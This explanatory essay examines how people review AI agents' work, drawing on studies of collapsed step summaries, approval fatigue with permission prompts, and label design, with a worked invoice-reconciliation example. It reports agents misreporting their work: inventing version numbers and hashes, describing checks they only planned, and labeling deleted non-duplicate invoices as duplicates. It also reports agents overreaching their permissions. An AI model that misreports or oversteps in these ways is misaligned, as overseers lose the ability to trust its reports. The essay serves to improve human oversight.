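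Seven said their agents produced too much to review completely, so skimming was partly a necessity. But skimming misses important parts that don't look important. Follow-up questions have a similar weakness. An accountant who asked the agent whether it had removed any rows would probably hear about the 43, but only someone already suspicious would think to ask.

Each participant then reviewed two long runs on research questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers, along with hypotheses, experiments and findings. The agent rejected or deferred about 28 options per run. In the ordinary workspace, it mentioned those options in its running commentary in the chat panel.

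Participants often failed to notice rejected options in the ordinary workspace's linear commentary. All of them preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and the median rating on that scale was 6.0 for Atlas and 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. One said that deferred hypotheses were visible in the tree but not "in the linear form". The commentary did include them, but a rejected option there is one sentence among hundreds, and nothing marks it as a decision. Its consequences may appear several screens later, so the reader has to notice it, remember it and connect it with those results. In Atlas, a rejected option is a separate branch that visibly stops.

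The deletion in step 7 would be just as easy to miss if it were one line in a long description of reformatted dates and trimmed spaces.

Suh and colleagues measured participants' opinions, not how many faults they found, and they say the study doesn't establish any improvement in accuracy. The third Magentic-UI study gives a good reason to treat opinions and accuracy separately, since people there became more confident without catching more wrong answers. The reviews in the Suh study were also short, about 20 minutes per run, and all the participants were new to Atlas.

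Six participants went on to use Atlas for their own work for about a week. One had gathered from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. But most of the six stayed in the chat and never found the alternative views of their papers and results on their own, even though they had all used Atlas in the earlier experiment.

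### When the reasoning is already on display

A designer might show everything so that people don't overlook hidden details. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with a language model's *reasoning trace*, the text in which it works towards an answer. They gave 559 people a chatbot and ten logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, a second also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full trace before they could press a button to reveal the answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten problems, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

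| What people saw | Average score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |

The researchers had predicted that either kind of trace would improve scores. The summary made no clear difference to scores or overestimation, but people who saw it trusted the AI more and found the chatbot more interesting. People with the full trace scored lower than both other groups and overestimated themselves more than the answer-only group. They did only half a point better than copying, while the other groups did more than a point better.

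In the full-trace group, 35% of people said they used the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, said they formed their own answer and compared it with the AI's. About one in ten people with the full trace found it a burden, and some asked the chatbot for a shorter version.

The comparison with the full trace is less reliable because those traces came from a different model. The model used in the other two conditions provided only summaries. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which both models performed equally well, but the models' styles and mistakes may still have differed. This doesn't affect the comparison between the summary and the bare answer, since both came from the same model.

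The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that showing people all the text, without giving them a way to test it, can make them more confident without making them more accurate. It doesn't show that opening steps is pointless. The experiment didn't include a trace that people could choose to expand, which some chatbots offer and which would be the closest match to a collapsed step. A trace of reasoning also differs from a record of actions, because people can check an argument about a logic problem only by thinking it through, whereas anyone can compare the invoice numbers in the details of step 7.

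### Approving an action and opening a step

The companies that sell agents could count how often users open collapsed details, but the figures published in 2026 are mostly about approval. Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users approve 97% of these requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

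This approval rate doesn't show that few users read the commands, since a user can approve a command with or without reading it carefully. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people may reject a harmless plan when they would prefer another.

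Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of decline as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Part of the drop could also be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the fastest clickers to begin with.

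Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Still, they could see the command without opening anything. They failed to read it properly, and would have failed in the same way if each request had shown all its details.

Other requests hide what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the approval covers whatever code the script contains. Approving it is very similar to approving a step from its label. The reports can't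 be used to estimate how often such approvals go wrong, because nobody files one when the script turns out to be harmless.

People who carefully review an agent's output may not review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests. An accountant could likewise read every line of an agent's final report without considering how the agent prepared the data.

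People don't necessarily become stricter when they get fewer requests and can set rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants decided on all 18 of an agent's actions, seven of which went beyond what it should have done. They approved 40% of the requests for those seven. Other participants first wrote rules that allowed some actions, blocked some and sent them the rest for a decision. This group got fewer requests but approved 67% of the overreaching requests they received. The two percentages are hard to compare because the rules had already blocked some overreaching actions. But 60% of all the overreaching actions still went ahead in this group, most of them because a participant approved them.

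Some users approve every request automatically. New users of Claude Code do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Experienced users do it more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage records that Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite. Instead of reviewing each request, they may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can work while somebody is watching, but it doesn't help the accountant, who came back when the run was over.

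None of these numbers measures how often reviewers expand a collapsed summary. Practitioners do look beyond the top level. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that they often rely on logs, changes and reasoning traces to understand what an agent has done.

### Three reasons for stopping

A reviewer may approve a run without opening a faulty step for at least three reasons. The top level may have met the reviewer's standard (satisficing). The reviewer may have correctly judged that opening the step wasn't worth the time. Or the reviewer may not have noticed that the step could be opened, or that its details contained a decision worth checking. Each explanation implies that a different change would increase checking.

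| Why the reviewer stopped | What should lead to more checking | Behavior that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The result seemed good enough | A higher standard, or a visible sign of trouble | Keeping five tuna recipes out of six |
| Checking wasn't worth the time | Higher stakes, likelier faults or quicker checks | Saying they would check less in everyday life when little was at stake |
| They didn't notice what was there | Pointing it out | Missing rejected options in a log that mentioned them |

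Participants thought aloud or explained their verdicts, which sometimes makes it possible to tell the third explanation from the other two. The person who saw that the agent was on the wrong website had noticed the fault. The six people in the second Magentic-UI study who believed they had checked thoroughly had not decided to leave something unchecked. A missed fault alone is not enough to tell the explanations apart, because someone who chooses not to look will also miss it.

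The Atlas experiment fits the third explanation well but doesn't rule out the second. The tree made rejected options both more noticeable and quicker to find. Participants may have known that a long commentary would contain rejected options and judged that 20 minutes was too short to find them. The week of free use separates the two explanations better, because people can't weigh the benefits of a view they haven't discovered.

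Satisficing and a justified estimate are much harder to tell apart. Reviewers who check only when the output looks wrong could be doing either, because a sign of trouble makes the result less satisfactory and also suggests a fault is more likely. "Probably good enough" could mean that the person stopped at the first acceptable list or decided that one more recipe wasn't worth another attempt.

The accuracy of the estimate matters, though. Across the three tasks in the first study, 16 of 31 completed attempts were wrong, so a few minutes of checking would have been worthwhile for anyone who needed the answers. But the participants had never used the system before and couldn't have known how often it failed. They also had little reason to care how much a family would save at the aquarium. Leaving the details closed may have been reasonable for them, even if it may have been a mistake for someone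 about to buy the passes.

An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by keeping the final result and the labels the same and changing only the stakes or the stated chance of a fault. Reviewers who weigh costs and benefits should open more steps when more is at risk, while those who stop because the top level looks good enough should open about as many as before, unless the higher stakes also raise their standard. None of the studies of agent reviewers described here made that comparison. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues did vary the reward, but participants had nothing to open.

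## Labels that hide a fault or draw attention to the wrong step

All three reasons for stopping depend on what the labels lead a reviewer to expect. A label can mislead in several ways, and the right fix depends on which one occurred. For example, never considering step 7 is a different problem from reading its label carefully and believing it.

| Problem with the label | Example from the invoice run | What reviewers are likely to do |
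|---|---|---|
| Too little scent | Step 7: "Cleaned up invoice data" | Read it, picture stray spaces and date formats, and move on |
| The same scent as every other label | Nine of the twelve steps: "Ran a script" | Open nothing, or open a few steps chosen by position |
| Scent for the wrong thing | Step 4: "Fixed an error while loading the ledger" | Open this step, find nothing serious and stop |
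| False | Step 7: "Removed 43 duplicate invoices" | Believe it, and give it as a reason for approving |

The last column is a prediction from foraging theory, supported in places by studies of people searching other kinds of material.

### Wrong guesses about closed steps

Henley explains in *A theory of how developers seek information* (2021) that foragers act on the value and effort they expect, not the actual value and effort. A label with too little scent, such as "Cleaned up invoice data", makes them greatly underestimate the value of the information behind it.

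Programmers often misjudge how much they will gain by going to another place in the code and how much effort it will take. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) studied these predictions. More than half of the developers' choices produced less value than they had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort. Earlier studies found that developers spend 35% to 50% of their time finding their way around code, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain these errors.

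People can be disappointed more than half the time without being bad at guessing. Even if their guesses were right on average, they would be disappointed about half the time, and probably more often, because they choose the option that looks best, which is often one they have overrated. When faults are rare, disappointment is almost guaranteed. With the earlier figures for the invoice run, 98.4% of openings would reveal no fault even if the accountant judged every step's chances perfectly. A company therefore can't conclude that its labels are bad just because reviewers usually find nothing, though repeatedly wasting time may well discourage them.

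The figures from Piorkowski and colleagues also cover only the places that developers chose to visit. Reviewers discover that they overrated a step when they open it, but they leave underrated steps closed, so they have no reason to read the next "Cleaned up" label differently.

People seem to get worse at guessing what they will find the more links away it is. Penney and colleagues, who studied people watching the video game StarCraft, mention earlier research in which programmers had great difficulty predicting how useful anything more than one link away would be and how much effort it would take to reach. The invoice numbers that expose the fault in step 7 could easily be two levels down, under the step and then under the command that deleted the rows, so the label would have to give the accountant some idea of both levels.

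Some faults arise only from a combination of steps. Suppose step 5 had shortened "Acme East" and "Acme West" to "Acme", and step 7 had then deleted an invoice from one because it matched an invoice from the other. Each step looks reasonable alone, and accurate labels on both might not reveal the fault. Piorkowski and colleagues call a similar problem "prey in pieces" and compare it to buying the parts of a coffeemaker from different stores and then having to assemble them.

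### "Read 3 files"

A list of labels can also fail because too many of them are the same. If nine of the twelve steps were labeled "Ran a script", the accountant would have no reason to open step 7 rather than any of the other eight, and two accountants reviewing the same run might open different steps. People also seem to lose interest in things that are repeated. The StarCraft viewers studied individual objects closely early in the game, when there were few of them, but paid much less attention to a type of unit once there were 50 of them.

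Claude Code's users argued publicly about labels of this kind in early 2026, after counts such as "Read 3 files" replaced the file names. Search labels also became counts, such as "Searched for 1 pattern". Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code doesn't explain the decision, but its January 27 entry mentions the collapsed groups and describes their wording changing from "Reading" during the work to "Read" afterwards.

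Many of the people who objected had been using the file names to decide when to step in. One wrote that seeing which files Claude was reading had often shown them when to interrupt and supply missing context. Another, who runs the technology side of an accessibility company and uses a screen reader, had a more serious complaint. Sighted users can skim past output they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. Without the file names in the ordinary display, this user had to choose between "no information" and "all information".

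Boris Cherny replied that Anthropic took accessibility seriously and that the program's "verbose mode" now did what the user wanted. The team had tried the shorter display internally for over a month. Cherny said most users preferred it but acknowledged that it had "missed the mark" for some, so Anthropic had changed verbose mode to show full file paths and moved the agent's reasoning and other details behind a keypress.

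That setting also had a misleading name. People who wanted one extra line of output had no reason to try something called "verbose", especially if they remembered how much it used to show. Several kept asking for a display with only the file paths, and bcherny kept replying that verbose mode now did exactly that. When someone suggested that a new name would have confused fewer people, bcherny agreed that the team probably should have renamed it.

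Anthropic also adjusted the default display. From February 17, a collapsed group showed the current file or search pattern under the count while the agent was working on it, which helps people who are watching. But the names disappear when the group is finished, according to the documentation of *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial patch that restores them. The documentation says the program already has the names and discards them when the row collapses, which makes a session's history harder to skim. An accountant who came back after the run would see only the counts.

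The patch's documentation also cites a request to Anthropic that had drawn 184 reactions. The claim that most users preferred the shorter display could still be true, because people who are content with a display rarely write in about it. But users could prefer the shorter display even if it isn't good enough for checking an agent's work.

A count can be useful when the reader knows what it should be. Suppose the accountant knows that 212 invoices came in during the quarter. "Read 180 invoice files" would then alert the accountant to a problem faster than any file name could. A programmer seldom knows how many files an agent should read, so two, three and four look equally plausible.

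Fitting more labels on the screen doesn't make up for weak ones. Pirolli, Card and Van Der Wege (2001) studied the Hyperbolic Tree, a display that enlarges the part of a hierarchy the user is looking at and shrinks the rest toward the edges. When the labels gave strong scent, people finished their searches faster than they did with the Windows file browser. When scent was weak, the file browser was faster, and people searched the crowded parts of the tree less efficiently. A compact summary might therefore beat a plain list in tests that use only well-labeled demonstration runs, but do worse than the list on the runs people actually have to review.

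### Watching the fights

The best evidence on scent that leads people to the wrong thing comes from a study by Penney and colleagues using StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and attack each other. They described the study as the first to apply information foraging to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users.

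The researchers recruited 20 students who had played StarCraft but didn't study computer science, and had them watch a 16-minute recorded game in pairs. They told the students that one of the players was an unfinished AI with some flaws. In fact, both players were human professionals, because the researchers couldn't find an AI that played well enough for the study. The students could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus with more detail. They had to write down every decision that seemed critically important to the outcome.

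Most pairs thought expansions were important. An expansion is a new base that gives a player more resources, and there were eight in the game. Eight of the ten pairs wrote down at least three of them, but only one wrote down all eight. If no pair wrote down the same expansion twice, the other seven missed 13 between them.

Penney and colleagues attributed nine misses to *distractor cues*, which draw people's attention to something of little value and away from something more important. In eight of the nine, the distractor was a group of units that were fighting or looked as if they might. One pair missed the last expansion while following groups of soldiers that turned out to be standing around.

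Crowding in the game explains some of the missed events. Five pairs missed the last expansion, when there were hundreds of objects and events to follow, but people also missed the one at a minute and a half, when there were only 13 objects. Fighting drew attention away from scouting too. Players sent out scouts throughout the game, but the pairs mostly stopped writing this down once the fighting began, even though one participant called good scouting "critical".

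Every pair listed at least one fight as a key decision, and fights made up 98 of the 228 decisions on the students' lists. But fights were also distracting, because they attracted attention whether or not they mattered. The word "error" in the label of step 4 has the same effect, since it makes the step look like the place to start even if its likelihood ratio is 1.

A distractor can be worse than no scent. An accountant who had time to open only one step, and chose it at random, would find step 7 once in twelve reviews. If the word "error" always led them to step 4, they would never find step 7, and they would also feel that they had checked the one thing that looked wrong.

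Spending more time may help, but not reliably. The pair that caught all eight expansions spent 55 minutes on the 16-minute game and rewound it 12 times. Another pair spent 61 minutes, rewound more often and still missed two.

The students spent some of their time finding information slowly when a faster way was available. To find out whether one of the players was building anything new, the pair that caught every expansion visited one building after another, which took seven moves. A menu that listed everything under construction would have taken two clicks. Dodge, Penney and colleagues found in *How the Experts Do It* (2017) that professional commentators almost always keep this kind of information on the screen. The students had received a short tutorial on the controls, so the overview was available to them, but they often didn't use it.

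A list of labels is easier to search than a StarCraft game because it stays still and a reviewer can reread it. A reviewer of twelve labels would probably miss less than these students did. Watching an agent at work is more like the game, because new actions keep pushing older ones up the screen.

The study also suggests that people are less likely to ask why when nothing looks odd. The students asked each other 202 questions during the game, 148 about what was happening and only 21 about why a player had or hadn't done something. About half of the "why" questions came after something unexpected. Two pairs asked no "why" questions and made remarks such as "This is a standard build". This evidence is thin, since one of those pairs asked only one question of any kind, though the other asked twelve. It also fits the behavior of the Magentic-UI reviewers who accepted wrong answers because the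 agent's steps seemed reasonable.

### Competing headings and unfamiliar words

Web designers can diagnose labels in more detail with the Cognitive Walkthrough for the Web, which Blackmon and colleagues developed to find navigation problems before visitors run into them. An analyst describes in writing what a visitor wants, then uses a statistical measure of similarity in meaning to compare that description with the headings and links on a page. The analyst looks for links with weak scent, words visitors don't know, and wrong headings or links that compete with the right ones.

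An accurate, specific label can still fail if it uses words the reviewer doesn't know. Suppose step 7 were labeled "Deduped df on composite key (vendor, amt)". A programmer could see the fault, which is that the agent treated any two rows with the same supplier and amount as duplicates. The accountant is better placed to see why this is wrong, knowing that suppliers often send several bills for the same amount, but might not understand the label. In click records, this failure looks the same as a vague label because the accountant opens nothing in either case, but adding more technical detail would make this label worse.

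When a summary groups its steps, the headings influence which group a reviewer opens. Suppose the invoice run put steps 2 to 7 under "Preparing the data" and steps 8 to 10 under "Checking the results". An accountant looking for mistakes would naturally open the second group. Everything in it would look right, because the agent had already deleted the rows that would have looked wrong. Even if step 7 had an excellent label, the accountant would never see it.

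A link can also draw attention away from another under the same heading. "Standardized dates and supplier names" and "Cleaned up invoice data" sound like two parts of one chore. An accountant who wanted to know whether the agent had changed any invoices might open step 5, find only reformatted dates, and assume that step 7 also changed only formatting.

The method fits reviewing imperfectly because it needs a stated goal and a correct link for that goal. "Is anything wrong with this run?" is too vague to compare with a label, and a sound run has no correct link. An analyst could use "find invoices that the agent left out" as the goal, which would show how weak step 7's label is, but someone would have to think of the fault beforehand.

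### When the label repeats the agent's mistake

The earlier labels were true, even when unhelpful, but "Removed 43 duplicate invoices" is false because five of the 43 were not duplicates. A reviewer could still reasonably think it a better label than "Cleaned up invoice data", because it is more specific and includes both the deletion and the number of rows.

The mistake can get into the label without anyone intending to mislead. The agent's code prints a count of 43 deleted rows, and the agent writes in its running commentary that it removed 43 duplicate invoices. If a program then makes labels by shortening the commentary, the label presents "duplicate" as a fact, although the agent only assumed it. A program could confirm the deletion by comparing the table before and after, but checking whether the rows were duplicates requires comparing invoice numbers, which the agent didn't do.

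Using a different model to write the labels doesn't solve this if the model sees only the agent's commentary, because even an accurate summary can repeat the commentary's errors. The green check marks in the Magentic-UI study went wrong in this way because they followed the agent's record.

Agents also report details they have made up. In April 2026, in *Issue*, a Hacker News thread of complaints about Claude Code, bcherny described the results of reading five transcripts from one user. The agent had invented a version number for Stripe's API, the end of a commit hash, and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning before giving these details, but was correct where it had reasoned at length. This is one user's experience and a preliminary diagnosis by the company that makes the agent, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show that specific details don't guarantee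 that a label is true, since an invented version number looks as precise as a real one.

An agent's stated intentions are another poor basis for a label. A user in the February thread had often seen Claude list several things in its reasoning that it needed to look into, and then not look into them. A label based on that reasoning would describe work that never took place. The accountant can't tell from the label "Compared totals by supplier" whether the agent made the comparison or only planned to.

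Some of the reviewers described earlier discovered false accounts, such as the shopping-cart log that disagreed with the browser, because they had something else to compare the account with. A reviewer who has only the account can't tell a false label from a true one, so we can't tell from these cases how many false labels go unnoticed.

False labels are especially persuasive when they agree with each other. If the final result is "No differences found" and step 9 is labeled "Confirmed that every invoice has a match", the accountant may count them as two reasons for confidence, although both come from the same agent working with the same incomplete table. Suppose reading this account once should halve the odds of a fault somewhere in the run, which lowers the chance from 21.5% to about 12%. An accountant who treats the label as separate confirmation would wrongly halve the odds again and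 arrive at about 6%.

Opening the step may not help either. If the details under "Removed 43 duplicate invoices" begin with the agent's explanation that it found and removed 43 duplicates, the accountant may take that as proof. The evidence against the label is in the invoice numbers further down. A company that treats every opened step as checked would record the faulty step as checked, and might conclude that its labels were working.

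The agent's reasoning can sometimes reveal that its account is false, since a reader may notice that the agent planned something and didn't do it. The user who had caught Claude doing this complained that hiding the reasoning had taken away the chance to step in. In another Hacker News discussion, bcherny explained that Anthropic had removed the reasoning from the default display because most people didn't look at it and leaving it out made the program respond faster. Users can turn summaries of it back on. But the share of people who read the reasoning is a poor measure of how useful it is for catching errors. If one reviewer in fifty reads it and finds the five missing invoices, hiding it would have saved the other forty-nine very little time.

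## Writing labels and choosing which steps start open

The designer of a summary can't know which runs will go wrong, but often knows many of the ways they could. For example, an accountant who has reconciled invoices for years could list most of the ways an invoice gets lost. That list is a better source of labels than the agent's commentary, which can repeat the agent's mistakes.

### From a possible fault to a label

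The designer can work in this order:

1. List the faults that would change the verdict. For a reconciliation, these include invoices that the agent never read, dropped along the way, matched to the wrong ledger entry or left out of its report.
2. Work out what each fault would leave in a step's record that routine work would not. When the agent drops an invoice, its table gets shorter. When it reformats a date, the table stays the same length.
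3. Put that difference in the label, as near the front as possible.
4. Check the label against the record.

"Cleaned up invoice data" fails at the second stage because it could equally describe a step that deleted rows or one that trimmed spaces. This difference is easy to report, since a program can count the rows before and after every step without knowing anything about invoices. Other faults are harder to report. For example, if the agent matches an invoice to the wrong ledger entry, every count may still be right, and a label can at most give the rule the agent used for matching.

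Word order matters because people may not read to the end of a label. In Fu and Pirolli's model, the seventh word of a link gets less than a third of the attention the first word gets. A narrow screen may also cut the label short, and reviewers can still understand "Deleted 43 invoice rows" if the rest is missing.

The last stage catches labels that are specific and wrong. Suppose the first draft for step 7 is "Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates; 5 had different amounts". That label would get the step opened, but the amounts were the same and the invoice numbers differed. An accountant who opened the step and found five pairs of equal amounts might decide the label was a mistake and the deletions were fine. The label should be "Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates; 5 had different invoice numbers". The word "as" matters too, since "43 duplicate invoices" would present the agent's assumption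 as a fact.

Sometimes the better fix is to have the agent compare invoice numbers and keep the five rows. But a different number doesn't prove that a row is a separate bill, because a supplier may reissue a bill under a new number, and the accountant is the one who can tell. If nobody thought of comparing the numbers, the label can still give the agent's rule: "Deleted 43 invoice rows with the same supplier and amount as another". Anyone who knows about the repeat orders would see the problem.

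Labels also have to mention an action every time it occurs. In the earlier example of 1,000 data-cleaning steps, the labels mentioned deleted rows on 10 of the 20 faulty steps and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Suppose the agent had actually deleted rows in 18 of the faulty steps and 176 of the sound ones, but many of the labels left this out. If the labels mentioned every deletion, a step whose label mentioned one would still have a 9.3% chance of being faulty, but reviewers who opened all such steps would see 18 faulty ones instead of 10. A label that didn't mention deletion would also be more reassuring, because the chance of a fault behind it would fall from 1.1% to about 0.25%.

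### Six labels from the invoice run

Suppose the agent found 250 invoice files, 38 of them duplicates. Of the 212 separate invoices, 207 were left after step 7.

| Step | Old label | New label | What the new label brings out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Found the quarter's invoice files | Found 250 invoice files for the quarter | Count |
| 4 | Fixed an error while loading the ledger | Loaded the ledger on the second try | Action |
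| 5 | Standardized dates and supplier names | Changed 9 supplier names to the ledger's spelling | Object |
| 6 | Converted foreign invoices to dollars | Converted 14 invoices to dollars at invoice-date rates | Assumption |
| 7 | Cleaned up invoice data | Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates; 5 had different invoice numbers | Failed check |
| 9 | Checked for unmatched items | Checked 207 of 250 invoice rows for unmatched items | Deviation from the request |

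The count in step 2 gives the accountant something to compare with. If they know that 212 invoices came in, a count of 250 would surprise them, though duplicates would explain it. They would also see that the 207 in step 9 is five too few.

The old label for step 4 drew attention to a date format. The new label starts with what the agent got done and still mentions the retry. This wording is safe only if the number of loaded entries equals the number in the ledger file, since an agent that skipped the entries it couldn't read would also have "loaded the ledger on the second try". If the numbers differ, the label should include how many entries are missing.

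The old label for step 5 gives dates and supplier names equal weight. The new label leaves out the dates because reformatting a date seldom loses anything, while renaming a supplier can turn two companies into one. A label for a step with many actions always has to leave something out, and the designer can use the list of faults to decide what.

An assumption is a choice the agent made because the request didn't specify what to do. In step 6, the agent had to pick an exchange rate, and the accountant knows which rate the company's books use.

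The accountant asked for a check of every invoice, but in step 9 the agent did less than that. The new label also gives a second chance to someone who skimmed past step 7. The final result should include the same numbers, because some people read nothing else.

When only one of these fits, a failed check should usually come first. Checks are designed to catch faults, so a failed one should have a much higher likelihood ratio than a deletion alone. A deviation comes next, because readers can compare it with the request. An assumption helps only readers who know enough to question it. "Planned the reconciliation" and "Saved the report and working files" can stay as they are, because these steps are dull and labels that show this save the reader time.

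### What one line can't hold

Furnas (1997), in *Effective View Navigation*, asked what it takes to find something in a large structure when people see only a small part at a time and move by choosing among the links in view. Furnas calls a sign of a distant item on a link *residue*, and counts it as good residue if following the link is a shortest way to the item. People can find an item from anywhere only if every place in the structure has good residue of it. A link's text therefore has to cover everything that lies in the link's direction. Furnas compares this to highway signs, which show what lies farther along a route as well as where the next exit leads.

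By this standard, the label of step 7 and the label of the command that deleted the rows both need to include some trace of the invoice numbers, which are two levels below step 7. If the steps have headings, the heading "Preparing the data" needs to include some trace of them too.

Link text must also be short. Listing everything under each link would satisfy the requirement, but for an agent's run that list is the raw record, which the summary was supposed to replace. Library catalogs and biological classifications can use short labels because many items share each category. Someone looking for cats can choose "animal", then "vertebrate", then "mammal", and the same labels also lead to thousands of other species. At the other extreme, Furnas considers a collection of completely unrelated things. No description of part of that collection is shorter than a list of its contents, so people can't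 navigate it by short labels.

The faults in agent runs seem more like the unrelated things than the animals. A deleted invoice, a wrong exchange rate and an email to the wrong supplier have little in common except that they are errors, and the agent hasn't detected them. Readers also have different questions. The label "Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates" helps the accountant, but it doesn't show whether the agent uploaded the invoices to an outside service, which a security officer might want to know.

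Furnas's requirement is stricter than a reviewer needs, because it assumes someone takes the shortest route without mistakes. An accountant reviewing a run can open the wrong step and come back. Furnas considers weaker requirements that allow such mistakes, but doubts that they change much, since people have time to explore only a little.

One of the ways out that Furnas mentions is to relabel the links according to what the person has asked for.

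### Labels fitted to a question

*Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval* (Tombros and Sanderson, 1998) tested this idea on search results. Twenty people, mostly postgraduate students, each received five search topics and a list of 50 *Wall Street Journal* articles per topic. They had five minutes to mark the relevant articles and could open the full text of any of them. Half saw each article's title and first few sentences. The others saw sentences that a program had chosen to match the search query.

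The program scored each sentence partly by its position and by how often its words appeared in the article. It then added the square of the number of words the sentence shared with the question, divided by the number of words in the question. Squaring favors sentences that contain several of the question's words.

In the invoice run, the method's scores would depend heavily on the question. If the question is the accountant's request, reduced to "match", "invoices" and "ledger", then "Deleted 43 invoice rows" and "Trimmed spaces in invoice dates" each score 1/3, because each matches only "invoices". If the question comes from the list of faults and contains "deleted" and "invoices", the first label scores 2/2 and the second 1/2. Labels fitted to the request would tend to repeat it, so the designer should fit them to the faults.

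Someone suggested that the fitted summaries had done better only because they were longer, so Tombros and Sanderson repeated the other condition with the same amount of text.

| | Fitted to the question | Title and first sentences | First sentences, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles found, of those examined | 66% | 50% | 48% |
| Marked articles that were relevant | 55% | 44% | 45% |
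| Articles examined per topic | 22.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Articles opened in full | 1.3% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

Longer summaries made people open fewer articles but didn't make them more accurate, while choosing better sentences did both. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted summaries, because the official judgments counted an article as relevant if it contained just a couple of relevant sentences, and the program was looking for those sentences.

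People with the fitted summaries opened about one article in 75, but they missed a third of the relevant articles, and nearly half of the ones they marked as relevant were irrelevant by the official standard. They had five minutes and long lists, so opening more might not have been worth the time. The better summaries may also have made them feel they didn't need to open the articles.

Tombros and Sanderson use an older distinction between *indicative* summaries, which help a reader decide whether the whole document is worth looking at, and *informative* summaries, which can stand in for the document. They judged their own summaries mainly as indicative, but readers used them almost entirely in place of the documents.

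Step labels can be indicative or informative. "Looked for duplicate invoices" is indicative because it describes what the step covers without giving the result. "Removed all duplicates" is informative because it gives the outcome, so the reader has less reason to open the step. This helps when a program has confirmed the outcome, such as the number of rows deleted, but it can mislead when the outcome is the agent's opinion, such as that all of those rows were duplicates. A label should leave that kind of opinion for the reader to judge. The new label for step 7 does this by giving the counts, 43 and 5, and leaving open whether the five were duplicates.

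Other research on search results also suggests that length matters less than content. In one experiment, 53 people searched news articles with each result shown as a title alone or as a title with one, two or four extracts. They considered the longer versions more informative, but identified relevant articles about equally well with all four. Longer versions made them more likely to click on both relevant and irrelevant results, so the extra text led people to open results more often without helping them choose better.

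Sachse (2019), in *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search*, found that the shortest extracts gave people too little information. Compared with medium extracts, five-line ones helped people who wanted to reach a particular website but hindered those who were looking for information. Reviewing a run is more like looking for information. A second line under each of twelve labels would double the length of the list, so it should be added only if it helps reviewers enough to justify the extra length.

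### Small charts and marks

Cues can be charts as well as words. In *Scented Widgets*, Willett, Heer and Agrawala (2007) put tiny charts on ordinary controls such as sliders and lists. They asked 28 students to find evidence for or against three claims, including one that technology was making occupations obsolete, in an interactive chart of the US workforce since 1850. For one claim, bars on the controls showed how often earlier users had visited each view. For another, the bars showed how many comments those users had left. The third had no bars.

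Over the whole experiment, the bars did not clearly change how many new findings people made. The researchers then excluded one claim that had few relevant views and looked at each person's first task. People with visit bars averaged 4.1 new findings, compared with 3.6 for those with comment bars and 1.9 for those with none. Only the visit bars had a statistically clear advantage, and no advantage appeared in later tasks. Even so, 24 of the 28 people ranked the version without bars as their least favorite. Extra cues may help most when a reviewer is new to an agent, and reviewers may still like the cues after they stop helping.

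The same kind of chart could show the number of rows in the agent's table after each step. In the invoice run, the bar would shrink by about a sixth at step 7, however the agent labeled it. Bars showing visits to each step would be riskier, because if the first reviewer left step 7 closed, they would steer the second away from it too. Willett and colleagues mention a system that instead grays out what people have already seen, to send others to the unexplored parts. A team of reviewers could use that to find the steps nobody has opened.

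Willett and colleagues also warn that too many cues clutter the view, and that people tend to use whatever stands out. A designer who worries about missed faults will be tempted to mark every doubtful step as notable. The next table shows the results for the 1,000 data-cleaning steps, 20 of them faulty, if reviewers open every marked step and no others. The costs and the chance of spotting a fault are the same as before, and the shares of steps marked are invented.

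| Steps with a mark | Steps opened | Faulty steps among them | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of faulty ones, 15% of sound ones | 163 | 16 | 605 minutes |
| 95% of faulty ones, 50% of sound ones | 509 | 19 | 403 minutes |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | −40 minutes |

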